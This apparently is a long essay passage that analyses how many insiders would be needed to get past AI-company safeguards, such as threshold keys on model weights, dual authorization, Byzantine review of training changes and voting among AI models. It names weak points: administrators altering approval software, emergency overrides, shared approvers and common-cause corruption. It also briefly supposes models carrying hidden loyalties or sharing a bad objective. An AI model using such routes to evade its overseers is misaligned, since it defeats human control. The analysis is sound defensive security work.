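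The other problem is with Rampart, the existing system that Anderson cited as an example of the techniques he needed. According to Castro and Liskov, Rampart relied on timely messages for its correctness. An attacker could slow down honest machines until the others judged them faulty and expelled them, which is usually easier than taking them over. A panel that drops members who don't respond would have the same weakness. Suppose that a usurper has corrupted two members of the panel of seven, which is within the original bound, and cuts off three honest ones. If the other four carry on as a smaller panel with a quorum of three, two quorums may have only the corrupt members in common, so those two can produce contradictory decisions. A panel is safer if it keeps requiring five votes from the original seven, even though three absences will then stop it.

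### When more than two are corrupt

The theorem does not cover a panel with three corrupted members. *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems* (Li and Mazières, 2007) gives an example of what can happen when corruption exceeds the limit. On a campus, four servers decide which ID cards open which doors, and the system is built to withstand one corrupted server. A door needs only two matching replies to open, so an attacker who controls two servers can open every door, including ones he never had access to. He can do this without leaving a trace in the logs.

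BFT2F, a variant of Castro and Liskov's protocol, fails less completely. With up to *f* corrupted servers, it gives the same guarantees as the original. With *f* + 1 to 2*f*, the system may stop, or it may split the honest servers into groups with different histories, but the corrupted servers can't invent requests that no user made. On the campus, the attacker might keep using a card after the university has cancelled it, but he can't get into new rooms, and he will leave evidence on at least one honest server.

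For a panel of seven, this protection would cover three or four corrupted members. The limit fits the five-vote quorum, because four corrupted members still need an honest member's vote for each decision. With five corrupted members, Li and Mazières say, no protocol can guarantee anything unless it gives up the ability to keep working when two or fewer fail. A group that values security over the ability to act can make that trade. At the extreme, the system stays consistent even with only one honest server, but any one failure can stop it, as with the panel in the last row of the table.

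The value of this partial protection depends on what the panel controls. Li and Mazières think a split history would do little lasting harm on the campus, where people would notice within hours or days that new cards didn't work on some doors. At a bank, a customer with $1,000 could withdraw it at one branch and again at another that had no record of the first withdrawal. On a railway, two groups of signals that each have data on only half the trains could cause a crash. A panel that commands armed machines seems closest to the railway.

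They suggest a partial remedy for the railway. A trusted device adds one to a counter every few seconds, and any train that stops seeing the number rise sounds an alarm. If the signalling system splits, the device's messages can reach only one side, so trains on the other side raise the alarm. To suppress it, the attacker must corrupt either another *f* servers or the device. On our panel, that would raise the number of members the usurper must win over from three to five, provided the usurper doesn't control the device.

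### Agreement on an illegitimate order

All of these counts assume that honest members vote against what the usurper wants, but the protocol gives them no reason to. An honest computer supports any request that has the right sequence number and a valid signature from someone entitled to make it. If the usurper is entitled to give orders, he needs no recruits on the panel, because the honest members will make sure that everyone carries out the same order.

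Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their safety guarantee doesn't stop a legitimate user from filling a shared file with garbage. They address this with access control, which checks what each user may do. Li and Mazières point out the same gap when an attacker has a user's signing key, since honest servers accept as legitimate any properly formed request he makes in that user's name.

Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they chose not to define a bad plan. They let each general form his own opinion and the majority decide. A few traitors can then tip the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly divided, in which case, the researchers reasoned, neither plan could be called bad. This reasoning works for generals who have looked at the same city and disagree about tactics, but not when an order is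 bad because it breaks the law. An order can be illegal even if loyal generals are evenly divided about it.

The count of five holds only if the members have a rule that tells them which orders to refuse. For example, the rule might forbid deploying the force inside the country without a court's signature. An honest member can check for the signature, and so can an AI model in the same seat. An order without it then needs five corrupted members, unless the usurper can corrupt the court or forge its signature.

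The number of recruits needed is less definite when the rule calls for judgement. If the members must refuse "unlawful" orders, some honest ones will read the law more generously than others, and for each one willing to approve a particular order, the usurper needs one fewer recruit. If two honest members think the order is lawful, he needs three recruits instead of five. But three honest members who object can stop an order even if everyone else supports it. For computers, Castro and Liskov rule out such differences by requiring every copy of the service to produce the same result when given the same request in the same state.

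The rule must also be harder to change than an ordinary order is to pass. Castro and Liskov's design lets users change access permissions by sending requests like any other, so the system can cut off a corrupted user everywhere at once. But if the usurper can submit such requests, he can ask the panel to stop requiring the court's signature before he asks it to deploy anything. Honest members who check only that a request is in order may mistake the change for routine administration.

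## Which AI safeguards have the form that these models describe?

At an AI company, the panel of seven could guard a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. It could also approve risky commands or review changes to a model's training, and some of its members could be AI models. The recruit count differs between these jobs, and for several of them the real count is lower than the written rule implies.

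### Weights in storage and weights in use

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where the company that developed it can't monitor its use. In May 2025 Anthropic gave this as the reason its ASL-3 security standard, the third in its series of safety levels, focuses on weights.

Threshold decryption fits a stored copy of a model almost exactly, because the usurper needs four of the panel's shares to read the file. It would suit the unrestricted model versions that Forethought worries about, if the AI company needs them only occasionally.

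These models of keyholders no longer fit once somebody runs the AI model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early draft of a standard for AI companies that want to withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states, points out that sensitive data must exist unencrypted while a chip computes with it. A company that serves an AI model to its staff all day therefore has unencrypted weights in its chips all day.

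In principle, the keyholders could run a model without ever putting its weights together. Suppose one weight is the secret 11 from the earlier 3-of-5 example, and the model has to multiply it by an input of 2. Each keyholder doubles her own share, modulo 17, so keyholders 1, 2 and 3 hold 2, 11 and 15. Combining these with the same multipliers as before would give 3×2 − 3×11 + 15 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17, as is 2 × 11 = 22. The keyholders wouldn't combine their shares at this point, because anyone who saw both the input 2 and the result 5 could work out the weight 11. They would carry the result into the next step as shares.

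The next step is harder, because the model multiplies this hidden result by another hidden weight. If each keyholder multiplies her two shares, the new points lie on the product of two parabolas, which takes five points to determine instead of three. After one more multiplication, even five keyholders are too few, unless they exchange messages after each step to get back to a parabola. A large model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes, so these messages would make it far slower than normal. The keyholders' machines would also have to take part in every answer.

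Thiergart and colleagues rely on hardware instead. They want AI chips that decrypt the weights only internally and prevent the surrounding computer, and even an administrator with full privileges on it, from reading the chip's memory. Such a chip can also prove to a distant party which software it is running. A panel could therefore release the weights only to chips that run approved code, and nobody would hold a readable file.

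Companies can't yet buy everything this requires. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers don't claim protection against physical attacks. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists for *AI Security Priorities*. *Confidential computing*, which protects data inside a chip while it is in use, ranked fourth in importance among the security priorities, and a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

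The draft standard also calls for protecting weights in use with hardware that limits how fast data can leave the secure area, a safeguard that doesn't depend on how many people agree. If a model's weights took up two terabytes and only two gigabytes could leave each day, copying them out would take a thousand days. Anthropic had a preliminary version of such limits in 2025. They help against thieves, but a usurper who runs the company may have no reason to steal the model, because he can use it where it is. Stopping him requires limits on what people may do with the model.

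### Approving an action

The threshold signature, which keyholders must produce afresh for each command, is the natural model for the draft standard's approval rule, called *dual authorization*. Two authorised people must approve any command on the company's list of privileged actions. Thiergart and colleagues want the list to concentrate on *covered models*, those a company has decided need this level of protection, and on the keys that protect them. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two approvers must be a custodian with the highest of five clearance levels. Custodians go through interviews and intensive monitoring, and the company rescreens them every 13 months. The draft also requires two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms where staff can reach the protected systems.

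Requiring one of the two approvers to be a custodian changes who can block an operation on the weights more than it changes who can carry one out. Suppose ten people are authorised and three of them are custodians. A usurper from outside the group still needs two recruits, but one must now be a custodian. A usurper who is a custodian still needs only one recruit, who can be any of the other nine. Under a plain two-of-ten rule, nine people would have to refuse in order to block an operation, but with the custodian requirement the three custodians can block it by themselves.

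A threshold of two people is low for anyone worried about a coup. The rule is meant to prevent one person from acting alone, which Thiergart and colleagues consider especially important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can. They leave open whether private vetting is good enough.

AI companies already describe similar rules. In July 2023 Anthropic recommended that nobody have permanent access to critical systems and that anyone who needs access ask a coworker to grant it for a limited time. By May 2025 it had automated this process for its own weights. An employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a justification, a second person approves the request, and the permission expires automatically. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval, multi-factor authentication and logging among the access controls on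 unreleased weights, but doesn't specify how many people must approve.

Anthropic said its approval rule makes "a compromise of any one user account" less likely to expose the weights. The ASL-3 standard excluded *sophisticated insiders*, defined as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request it. Those are the people most likely to be keyholders. Such an insider needed to recruit only the colleague who approves the request, and Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop such an insider. This scope applied under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The company had moved to version 3 by February 2026, when it published its first Risk Report.

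The approver in a system like Anthropic's also sees a request and a reason, while the employee may do the work alone. If the reason is false but convincing, the approver may grant the request without having been recruited. The draft's rule about two people in the room narrows this gap, because the second person can watch the first.

### Rules enforced by mathematics and rules enforced by software

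Thiergart and colleagues accept either of two mechanisms for dual authorization. In *cryptographic split knowledge*, each person holds only part of a key, as in Shamir's scheme. In an approval workflow, a program collects the approvals and then lets the command through. The two may look the same to the person who clicks "approve", but the number of people an attacker must recruit can be very different.

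A divided key needs no separate mechanism to enforce its threshold, but an approval program can act without approvals and waits for them only because of a setting. If one administrator can change that setting, recruiting that person is enough to bypass the rule, whether it requires two approvals or seven. In general, the number of people who must be recruited is the smaller of the number of approvals required and the number of people needed to change the program.

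Suppose our panel's four-of-seven rule runs on ordinary company software that any two engineers on one team can update. Corrupting two people is then enough to defeat the rule, and neither has to be on the panel. Raising the threshold from four to five wouldn't help. The company would have to require four of the panel's approvals for every update to that software and to the systems it depends on, such as the one that matches logins to people.

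A system that uses threshold signatures still depends on software to check them. Anyone who can replace the checking device, or change which public key it accepts, can make it accept a different group's signatures. But a signature checker can be small, and the company can build it into hardware, which makes it much easier to protect than a whole approval system. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which the draft builds on, treats hardware enforcement as stronger than software enforcement for this kind of separation.

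Hardware can also move the weak point to another organisation. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to accept only low-level software that the manufacturer has signed, and to check the signature with keys embedded at the factory. The data centre's administrators then can't alter the chip's protections, but the people who control the manufacturer's signing key can, so they count as keyholders too, even if they have never heard of the panel.

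Outsiders can't easily tell how many people could change a company's rules. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a generic AI developer from public documents and analysed it with methods that safety engineers use for complex systems. They found the mechanisms that enforce rules on access and commands, but not who writes the rules. They note that such people may exist inside the companies without any public mention of them. Without knowing who these people are, an outsider can't work out the recruit count.

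Exceptions can lower it too. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as an improvement it was still working on. Every company has some exceptions because people have to repair broken systems, but an approval rule with an emergency override protects no better than the rule for using that override.

### Agreeing on what changed

Hidden loyalties of the kind Forethought describes could enter a model through its training or its standing instructions, so a company might ask several people to review every change to either. Requiring signatures from four of seven reviewers wouldn't be enough, because one corrupt reviewer could sign two contradictory plans for the same training run, each with a different three of the six honest reviewers. Both plans would then be approved, and each honest reviewer would know of only one.

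This safeguard needs agreement on a single record, which is the problem that Byzantine protocols solve. Each change gets a number and a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that in practice identifies the exact files. With a quorum of five, the numbers of keyholders an attacker must recruit are the same as for the panel's orders. The computers that train the model must also check for the five signatures, because an accurate record alone would not stop them from using an unapproved change.

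Anthropic's published practice is simpler than this. In code repositories that contain weights or security systems, it requires cryptographic signatures on changes, additional reviews for some of them, and a designated team for each critical part. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. The signatures establish who made a change. But if a single central repository holds the record, the Byzantine count doesn't apply, and the protection again depends on how many people can alter the repository.

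A complete, ordered record also doesn't guarantee a good review. Carlucci and colleagues note that code reviewers judge each change separately and may miss the combined effect of many changes. Reviewers could use the record to examine that effect, but somebody has to be given the job, and reviewers would also have to recognise a harmful change. It is easier to check that everyone has approved the same training data than to predict what a model will learn from it, and honest reviewers who can't tell that the data is harmful will sign it.

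### AI models that vote

A company could compare the outputs of several models instead of reviewing how one model was made. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose giving the same input to several models and acting only on an output that a quorum supports. Following Castro and Liskov, they use 3*f* + 1 models and a quorum of 2*f* + 1 to tolerate *f* faulty models. Tolerating one faulty model therefore takes four models, three of which must agree, and up to four times the computation. They support the proposal with theory and with precedents such as the Space Shuttle's redundant flight computers, but they report no experiment with AI models.

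The fourth model isn't always necessary. Ann, Ben and Cara couldn't cope with one traitor because Ann had only Cara's word for what Ben had told Cara. If a trusted program receives each model's answer directly, three models and a majority vote are enough, and deVadoss and Artzt mention this as the simpler choice. But the program is a rule enforced by software, so whoever can change it can choose the output without corrupting any model.

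The quorum also has to grow with the number of models. With five models and one possible fault, deVadoss and Artzt mostly recommend waiting for four votes, but they once suggest that a robot could act after three. By the overlap formula, two groups of three out of five may share only one model, which could be the faulty one. Two groups of four share at least three models. So the robot should wait for four votes if contradictory commands would be dangerous.

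Votes also have to be comparable, and two honest language models rarely write the same text. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a short list of choices, such as "brake" or "continue". In a safeguard against seizing power, the models could vote on whether to allow a request. These votes can be counted, but honest models can still disagree, as honest panel members can.

The formula counts models rather than people. To control three of the four votes, a usurper needs people who can retrain or re-instruct three models, and if one company made all four, a single team might be enough. deVadoss and Artzt recommend using models with different designs and training data, ideally from different vendors. With four vendors, the usurper would need help at three. They also warn that the guarantee fails if more than *f* models share a flaw, and that models with the same bad objective could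 "consistently agree on a bad decision". Thiergart and colleagues apply the same idea to encrypted links between buildings, requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

### Alarms that one person can raise

An example in deVadoss and Artzt's paper shows where voting is the wrong design. Four of a car's five models classify an object on the road as a plastic bag. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, but the car drives on. If the fifth model was right, the vote overruled the only warning. deVadoss and Artzt recognise the trade-off, and note that requiring three of five models to flag a hazard raises the chance of missing one that only a specialised model can detect.

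One honest party should be enough to raise a warning. If any one of seven people who read a company's activity logs can raise the alarm, a usurper has to silence all seven. That number comes from the blocking formula in threshold cryptography, *n* − *t* + 1, with *t* set to one. But one mistaken or malicious reader can also raise a false alarm. If the rule requires two readers, a false alarm takes two such readers, but a usurper has to silence only six.

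The right number of readers depends on what the alarm does. If it only makes an outside investigator look at the logs, a false alarm wastes a few hours and one reader should be enough. If it shuts down a system that hospitals rely on, the company may reasonably want two or three.

The high count also depends on how the logs reach the readers and where the alarm goes. If one administrator prepares the logs for all seven readers, the usurper may need to corrupt only that administrator. The alarm must reach somebody outside the usurper's control, because even seven honest readers can't stop him if they all report to him.

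Stopping a dangerous system is more like raising an alarm than like starting the system. In its notes on dual authorization, NIST asks organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety calls for an immediate response. A company could require four people to approve wider permissions for a model but let any one of them suspend the model. By contrast, the public documents that Carlucci and colleagues analysed named somebody who could expand a model's deployment but nobody who could cut it back.

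The table gives the counts for a usurper who has no seat on the panel. The panel has seven members in every row except the last. The counts assume that honest members refuse what he wants, and that nobody can change the software behind the rule with fewer recruits.

| What the safeguard protects | Model that fits | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Threshold decryption, 4 of 7 | 4 to read the file, but no further protection once the weights are in use |
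| Privileged actions | Threshold signature, 4 of 7 | 4 for each new action (2 under the SL5 draft's rule, including a custodian for operations on weights) |
| Changes to training or instructions | Byzantine agreement on one record, quorum of 5 | 3 to get conflicting versions accepted, 5 to pass a change that every honest reviewer opposes |
| Warnings about misuse | One honest party is enough | 7 to silence the alarm |
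| Outputs that four AI models vote on | Byzantine agreement, quorum of 3 | As many people as it takes to alter 3 of the models |

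## How are recruits counted when keyholders differ and there are several routes?

Under the SL5 draft, two approvals are enough for an operation on the weights if at least one comes from a custodian, so the rule doesn't fit the formula "any *t* of *n*". A usurper facing such a rule has to win over particular people. To count the recruits he needs, we have to work out which groups can act and then find the smallest.

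### Listing the groups that can act

The list of all groups able to perform an action is its *access structure*. Ito, Saito and Nishizeki (1993), in *Multiple assignment scheme for sharing secret*, defined access structures for secrets divided into shares, building on a 1987 conference paper. For a 3-of-5 key, the list contains the ten possible trios and every larger group. It can contain any groups, as long as adding people to a listed group always gives another listed group. Benaloh and Leichter (1990), in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, found it hard to imagine a meaningful scheme without this property. An extra conspirator might report the others to the police, but she can't make their shares stop working.

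Suppose our panel of seven has four engineers and three outside trustees, and an action needs two engineers and one trustee. Of the 35 possible trios, 18 can act. A usurper without a seat needs at least three recruits, as he would under a plain 3-of-7 rule. But a group of four can't act if it consists of all four engineers, or of three trustees and one engineer. The number of corrupted keyholders therefore no longer determines whether the key is safe.

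Benaloh and Leichter proved that giving some people extra shares in an ordinary threshold scheme doesn't always achieve the same effect. In their example, Ann and Ben can open a secret together, and so can Cara and Dan, but no other pair can. Either Ann or Ben must hold at least half the shares needed, and so must either Cara or Dan. Those two could then open the secret together, which the rule forbids.

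Giving some keyholders extra shares doesn't work for the engineers and trustees either. If two engineers and a trustee can act but four engineers can't, a trustee must on average hold more shares than two engineers combined. If one engineer and three trustees also can't act, an engineer must on average hold more shares than two trustees combined, which contradicts the first requirement.

The dealer can solve this by dividing the secret twice. Let the secret be 11 again, modulo 17. The dealer picks a random number, say 15, and finds that adding 13 to it gives 11. The dealer gives 13 to every trustee and divides 15 among the engineers with the line 15 + 3x, which gives them the shares 1, 4, 7 and 10. Engineers 2 and 4 can calculate 2×4 − 10 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17, and any trustee can supply the 13. Without a trustee, all four engineers together know only the 15, and the secret could still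 be any of the seventeen numbers.

Benaloh and Leichter showed that repeated division of this kind can enforce every access structure. Ito and colleagues had already found a general method, which is easiest to picture with the padlocks on Shamir's cabinet. The cabinet gets one lock for each of the largest groups that should be unable to open it, and everyone outside that group gets a key to that lock. The panel has five such groups: the four engineers together, and each engineer with all three trustees. Any trustee can open the first lock. Each engineer can open three of the other four, so any two engineers can open all four.

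Both methods can become unwieldy. For an arbitrary list, the number of locks can grow exponentially with the number of people, and Benaloh and Leichter found that their own method needs too many shares for most possible lists. Rules that a company could write in a sentence or two are usually short enough to avoid the problem.

### Listing the groups that might conspire

A designer can also start by listing every group that the system must withstand if all its members are corrupted at once. This list is called an *adversary structure*. *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation* (Hirt and Maurer, 2000) studies such lists for parties that compute a result from private data without revealing the data to one another. The usual bound of "any three of seven" is one possible list. Another might include a group of four engineers who are close friends but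 leave out a group of three members who would never cooperate.

Some lists set requirements that no design can meet. Suppose the list includes both the four engineers and the three trustees, who together are all the keyholders. The key has to work when the engineers refuse to use it, so the trustees must be able to use it on their own. But the trustees are also on the list, so they must not be able to. The designer can avoid this contradiction only if no two groups on the list together include every keyholder. If the list is "any *f* of *n*", this condition is *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1.

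When keyholders must agree by sending messages without signatures, no *three* groups on the list may together include everybody. The reason is the same one that ruled out agreement among six generals with two traitors, except that Ann, Ben and Cara would each play all the members of one group. For a threshold, this condition gives the Byzantine bound of *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. Brazitikos and Zikas, in *General Adversary Structures in Byzantine Agreement and Multi-Party Computation*, state that if messages arrive on time, agreement is possible exactly when the list meets this condition.

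The condition for calculating with private data depends on what corrupted members can do. *General Adversaries in Unconditional Multi-party Computation*, by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer, summarizes Hirt and Maurer's results, which give the two-group condition for members who follow the procedure but pool what they learn, and the three-group condition for members who may do anything. The two-group condition is enough even against members who may do anything if everyone can hear the same broadcast and the designer accepts a tiny chance of error.

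A list can match the real dangers better than a threshold, but it can't remove them all. Hirt (2001), in *Multi-party computation*, points out that a system can withstand some conspiracies larger than the threshold if it gives up protection against certain others. A 4-of-7 key withstands any three corrupted members. If it must also withstand all four engineers, it has to give up withstanding the three trustees. Either the three trustees or any four members other than the four engineers can then use the key. The smallest group able to use it has fallen from four people to three, so the change makes sense only if the three trustees are much less likely to conspire than the engineers.

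A panel that needs Byzantine agreement may have to give up more. Seven members can withstand any two traitors. To also withstand Ann, Ben and Cara as traitors together, the panel must give up protection against at least three pairs among the other four members, one for each way of splitting those four into two pairs.

Members may also fail in different ways. One may lie, another may only leak what she knows, and a third may disappear. For calculations with private data, Brazitikos and Zikas cite a threshold formula in which three times the number of liars, plus twice the number of leakers, plus the number who disappear must be less than *n*, the number of members. A panel of seven can therefore withstand one of each, because 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. No such sum works for lists of groups, which must meet two more complicated conditions.

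### Bell-ringers, servers and auditors

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for smart contracts, used access structures and what he called attack structures to describe institutions. In an essay on distributed security, he argued that the members of an important service are never all trustworthy and never all malicious. A designer should therefore work out, for each property of the service, which groups have to behave correctly and which groups could destroy that property.

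One of his examples is the medieval bell tower. The larger towers had at least two resident ringers, and it took two of them colluding to ring a false hour. No number of ringers could tell different people different times, because everyone heard the same bell. An employer in league with the Church might lengthen the whole town's working day, but he couldn't use the bell to send only his favourites home early. People could also check the time themselves, for example with the marked candles that miners carried.

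Breaking one property of a system can take many more recruits than breaking another, as with a key that is hard to use and easy to block. Szabo describes an anonymous mail system, designed by the cryptographer David Chaum, that passes each message through several servers. Nearly all the servers would have to collude to trace a message, but any one of them can stop it from arriving. Szabo thinks this is a sensible trade, because the sender can remedy the loss of a message but nobody can undo a breach of privacy.

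Szabo then relies on audits, reputations and blacklists only to keep actual conspiracies smaller than the largest the system can withstand. He considers this much easier than making a single trusted party safe. On our panel with a 4-of-7 key, an auditor would only have to establish that at most three members are corrupt. This explains well what background checks on keyholders are for, and it supports the corruption bound in a way the theorems can't. But the essay offers no evidence about how well audits keep human conspiracies small.

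Szabo also advises designers to spread a service across organisations and jurisdictions, because he thinks insiders carry out more attacks than intruders do. This matters most when several keyholders share an employer, since they may then be less independent than their number suggests.

The count should also include auditors. If the panel's auditor can only report what he finds, corrupting him removes a check but doesn't open the vault. If he can also choose the panel's members, recruiting him may be enough to open it.

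### Several gates and several routes

The *smallest sufficient group* is the smallest set of people whose joint action gets past the whole safeguard. Finding it requires two rules:

- If any one of several routes is enough, the count is that of the route needing the fewest people.
- If a usurper must pass several gates, the count is the number of *different* people in the smallest group that can pass them all.

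Suppose that three of five approvers must agree to release an AI model from storage, and then two of four operators must agree to run it. If nobody holds both jobs, a usurper needs five recruits. Each person who holds both jobs lowers that number by one, to a minimum of three.

| People who sit on both panels | People in total | Recruits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |

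In the last row, the second gate adds nothing to the count. The company's records would still show five approvals for each use of the model, which could give a false impression of how many people approved it. The company could restore the count to five by barring anyone from approving the same action at both gates, provided the usurper can't change that restriction.

The rule about routes also covers administrators who can change a safeguard's settings. If one administrator acting alone can replace the list of keyholders for a 4-of-7 vault, the vault has a route that takes four people and a route that takes one, so its count is one. If changing the list required two of three administrators, the count would be two.

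Under these rules, subtracting one when the usurper is himself a keyholder is right only if he belongs to a smallest sufficient group, not in every case. If he holds one of the seven seats, he still needs to recruit the administrator, so his seat doesn't reduce the number of recruits.

Suppose this vault is the first of two gates, and the second requires two of four operators, none of whom are keyholders. An attacker who uses the intended route must recruit six people, four keyholders and two operators. With the administrator's shortcut past the first gate, the attacker needs only three, or two if the administrator is also an operator. The shortcut cuts the number of recruits by at least half, even though the second gate works as designed.

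Recruits have to be counted across the whole safeguard at once, because finding the smallest group for each gate and combining the results can give too high a number. Suppose Ann can open the first gate alone, or Ben and Cara can open it together, while the second gate needs both Ben and Cara. The smallest group for the first gate is Ann, and adding Ben and Cara for the second makes three. But Ben and Cara can pass both gates without Ann, so the correct count is two.

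### Why finding the smallest group can be hard

Shamir's padlocks show why the general problem is difficult. The cabinet has many locks, and any one of a lock's keyholders can open that lock. To open the cabinet, a group must include at least one keyholder for every lock. Mathematicians call such a group a *hitting set* because it "hits" each lock's set of keyholders.

Finding the smallest hitting set is *NP-hard*, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every example as the examples grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Any hitting-set problem can be turned into a safeguard by making one gate for each set and letting any member of that set open it. The smallest group that can pass all the gates is then the smallest hitting set, so a method that quickly found the smallest sufficient group for every safeguard would also quickly solve every hitting-set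 problem.

The obvious shortcut is to recruit whoever can open the most gates, then whoever can open the most of those that remain. It can fail even with five people and six gates:

| Gate | People who can open it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | Ann, Ben |
| 3 | Ben, Dan |
| 4 | Ann, Cara |
| 5 | Ann, Cara |
| 6 | Cara, Eve |

The shortcut starts with Ann because she can open four gates and nobody else can open more than three. No single person can open both of the remaining gates, 3 and 6, so the shortcut gives a total of three recruits. But Ben and Cara can open all six gates between them. A security team that relied on the shortcut would think an attacker needed three recruits when two are enough.

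The difficulty applies to problems of unlimited size, but a single organisation is usually small enough for a computer to try every possibility. If forty people have some access that matters, there are 760,098 groups of one to five people, and a computer can test them all in seconds. It can start with single people, go on to pairs and then larger groups, and stop at the first group that succeeds, so the weakest safeguards take the least time to find. If every group of up to five fails, at least six recruits are needed, which may be all the company wants to know.

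A thousand people can form about eight trillion groups of five, which makes checking every group much harder. But many of those people have identical access. If ten engineers have the same permissions, it doesn't matter which two of them the usurper recruits, so the computer needs to consider only how many recruits have each set of permissions.

Systems that must consult such lists while they run face a tighter limit than an audit does. *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation* (Hirt and Tschudi) expects an adversary structure for 25 parties to contain about a million groups. It says a protocol whose messages grow in proportion to the list might be acceptable, while one whose messages grow with the cube of the list's length might be useless. For structures that differ from a threshold in only a few places, *Compact Adversary Structures* (Hirt, 2016) proposes recording just the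 exceptions. An organisation counting recruits can run the full search, because it needs to do so again only when someone's access changes.

Getting the list of people right is usually harder than computing the number of recruits. The company has to find out who can reset a password, restore a backup, install software on a keyholder's laptop or change the permissions of any of these people. Some may work for a supplier. For example, a list drawn up from the company's own staff records would omit the people who control a chip manufacturer's signing key.

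### What the number means

Suppose a search finds that the smallest sufficient group has three people. Then no two people can get past the safeguard by any route on the list. If everyone who gives an approval understands what it is for, a usurper outside the group needs at least three knowing participants. He may need more, because the three people the search found might refuse, or he might need others to run the model once he has it.

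The bound is valid only for the listed routes. A route that the company missed can lower the true count but can't raise it, because a usurper can ignore any route that doesn't suit him. If an auditor later discovers an old maintenance account that gives one engineer access to everything, the count drops from three to one, though the three-person route hasn't changed. Three was only an upper limit for the safeguard as a whole. A claim that "a coup would need three insiders" is hard to assess without a list of the routes that someone checked.

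Counting recruits this way also treats every person as equally hard to win over. Garay, Johnson and colleagues criticise a similar habit among cryptographers, who have traditionally treated corrupting a party as one simple, uniform step. They propose models in which the adversary must spend resources on each party, and some parties take more to corrupt than others. The smallest group may then not be the easiest to recruit. If one route needs two judges and another needs three administrators who have already quarrelled with their employer, the recruit count is two, but a usurper might reasonably start with the administrators.

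## What happens when one cause can corrupt several keyholders?

The theorems do not assume that parties are corrupted independently of one another. If they did, they would apply poorly to seven colleagues with the same boss. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes using a quorum of language models as validators, nevertheless contains the sentence "Classical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (BFT) assumes independent node failures".

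The proofs don't assume that keyholders are corrupted independently, because they already let one adversary direct all *f* corrupted parties. They do assume that a fixed fraction of the servers is honest, which Li and Mazières call a strong assumption. If one bribe wins over three members of a panel with a 4-of-7 key, the theorem still holds, because three members can't use the key.

Independence matters for the corruption bound, the other half of the guarantee. A designer who says that four corrupt members are very unlikely is usually assuming that each corruption would be a separate unlikely event. Some protocol papers list independent failures among their assumptions, which may be how the confusion began, but the assumption serves only to make the bound believable.

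### The chance of four bad keyholders

Suppose each of the seven keyholders has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that a particular four are corrupt and the other three honest is 0.05⁴ × 0.95³. There are 35 ways to choose the four, so the chance that exactly four are corrupt is 0.000188. The chance that at least four are corrupt is 0.000194, or about 1 in 5,000.

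Now add a 1% chance of a *common cause*, one event, person or flaw that corrupts several keyholders at once. Here it corrupts all seven. The panel fails if the common cause occurs, or if it doesn't occur and four members go bad anyway:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000194 = 0.0102

That is about 1 in 98, some fifty times higher than before. A larger panel doesn't help:

| Rule | Chance of failure, independent corruption only | Chance of failure with a 1% common cause |
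|---|---|---|
| 4-of-7 | 0.000194 | 0.010192 |
| 6-of-11 | 0.0000058 | 0.010006 |
| 8-of-15 | 0.00000018 | 0.010000 |

Going from seven keyholders to fifteen makes the first figure about a thousand times smaller but hardly changes the second, which can never fall below 0.01. Requiring all seven approvals wouldn't help either, because the common cause corrupts all seven keyholders. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a similar lower bound for groups of AI models that answer the same question. If there are questions that no model answers correctly, adding models can't reduce the rate at which they all fail together below the share of such questions.

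The common cause raises each keyholder's risk from 5% to just under 6%, but the panel does worse even without that increase. If the independent risk drops to about 4%, keeping each keyholder's total at 5%, the panel still fails with probability 0.0101.

A common cause that corrupts only three of the seven keyholders isn't enough to use the key. The usurper then needs one of the other four, and there is an 18.5% chance that at least one of them is corrupt. This brings the panel's total risk to about 0.002, ten times the risk when keyholders are corrupted independently. More keyholders help in this case. On a 6-of-11 panel, the usurper would need three of the remaining eight, and the risk falls to about 0.00006. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether any one cause can corrupt enough keyholders to reach the threshold.

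The 5% and 1% figures are invented, but the common cause adds more risk than independent corruption unless its probability is below about 1 in 5,000.

Frank, Giridharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* that designers should replace the fixed limit of *f* failures with each machine's own probability of failing. This describes unequal machines better than a single number can. But it also makes modeling common causes more important, because a designer who only multiplies the individual probabilities is assuming independent failures and will get the more reassuring figures in the table.

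### Twenty-seven programs written separately

Software engineers once hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then choosing among the outputs by vote. The case for this method, called N-version programming, depended on the assumption that independently written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

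Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a program that had already been run on several million.

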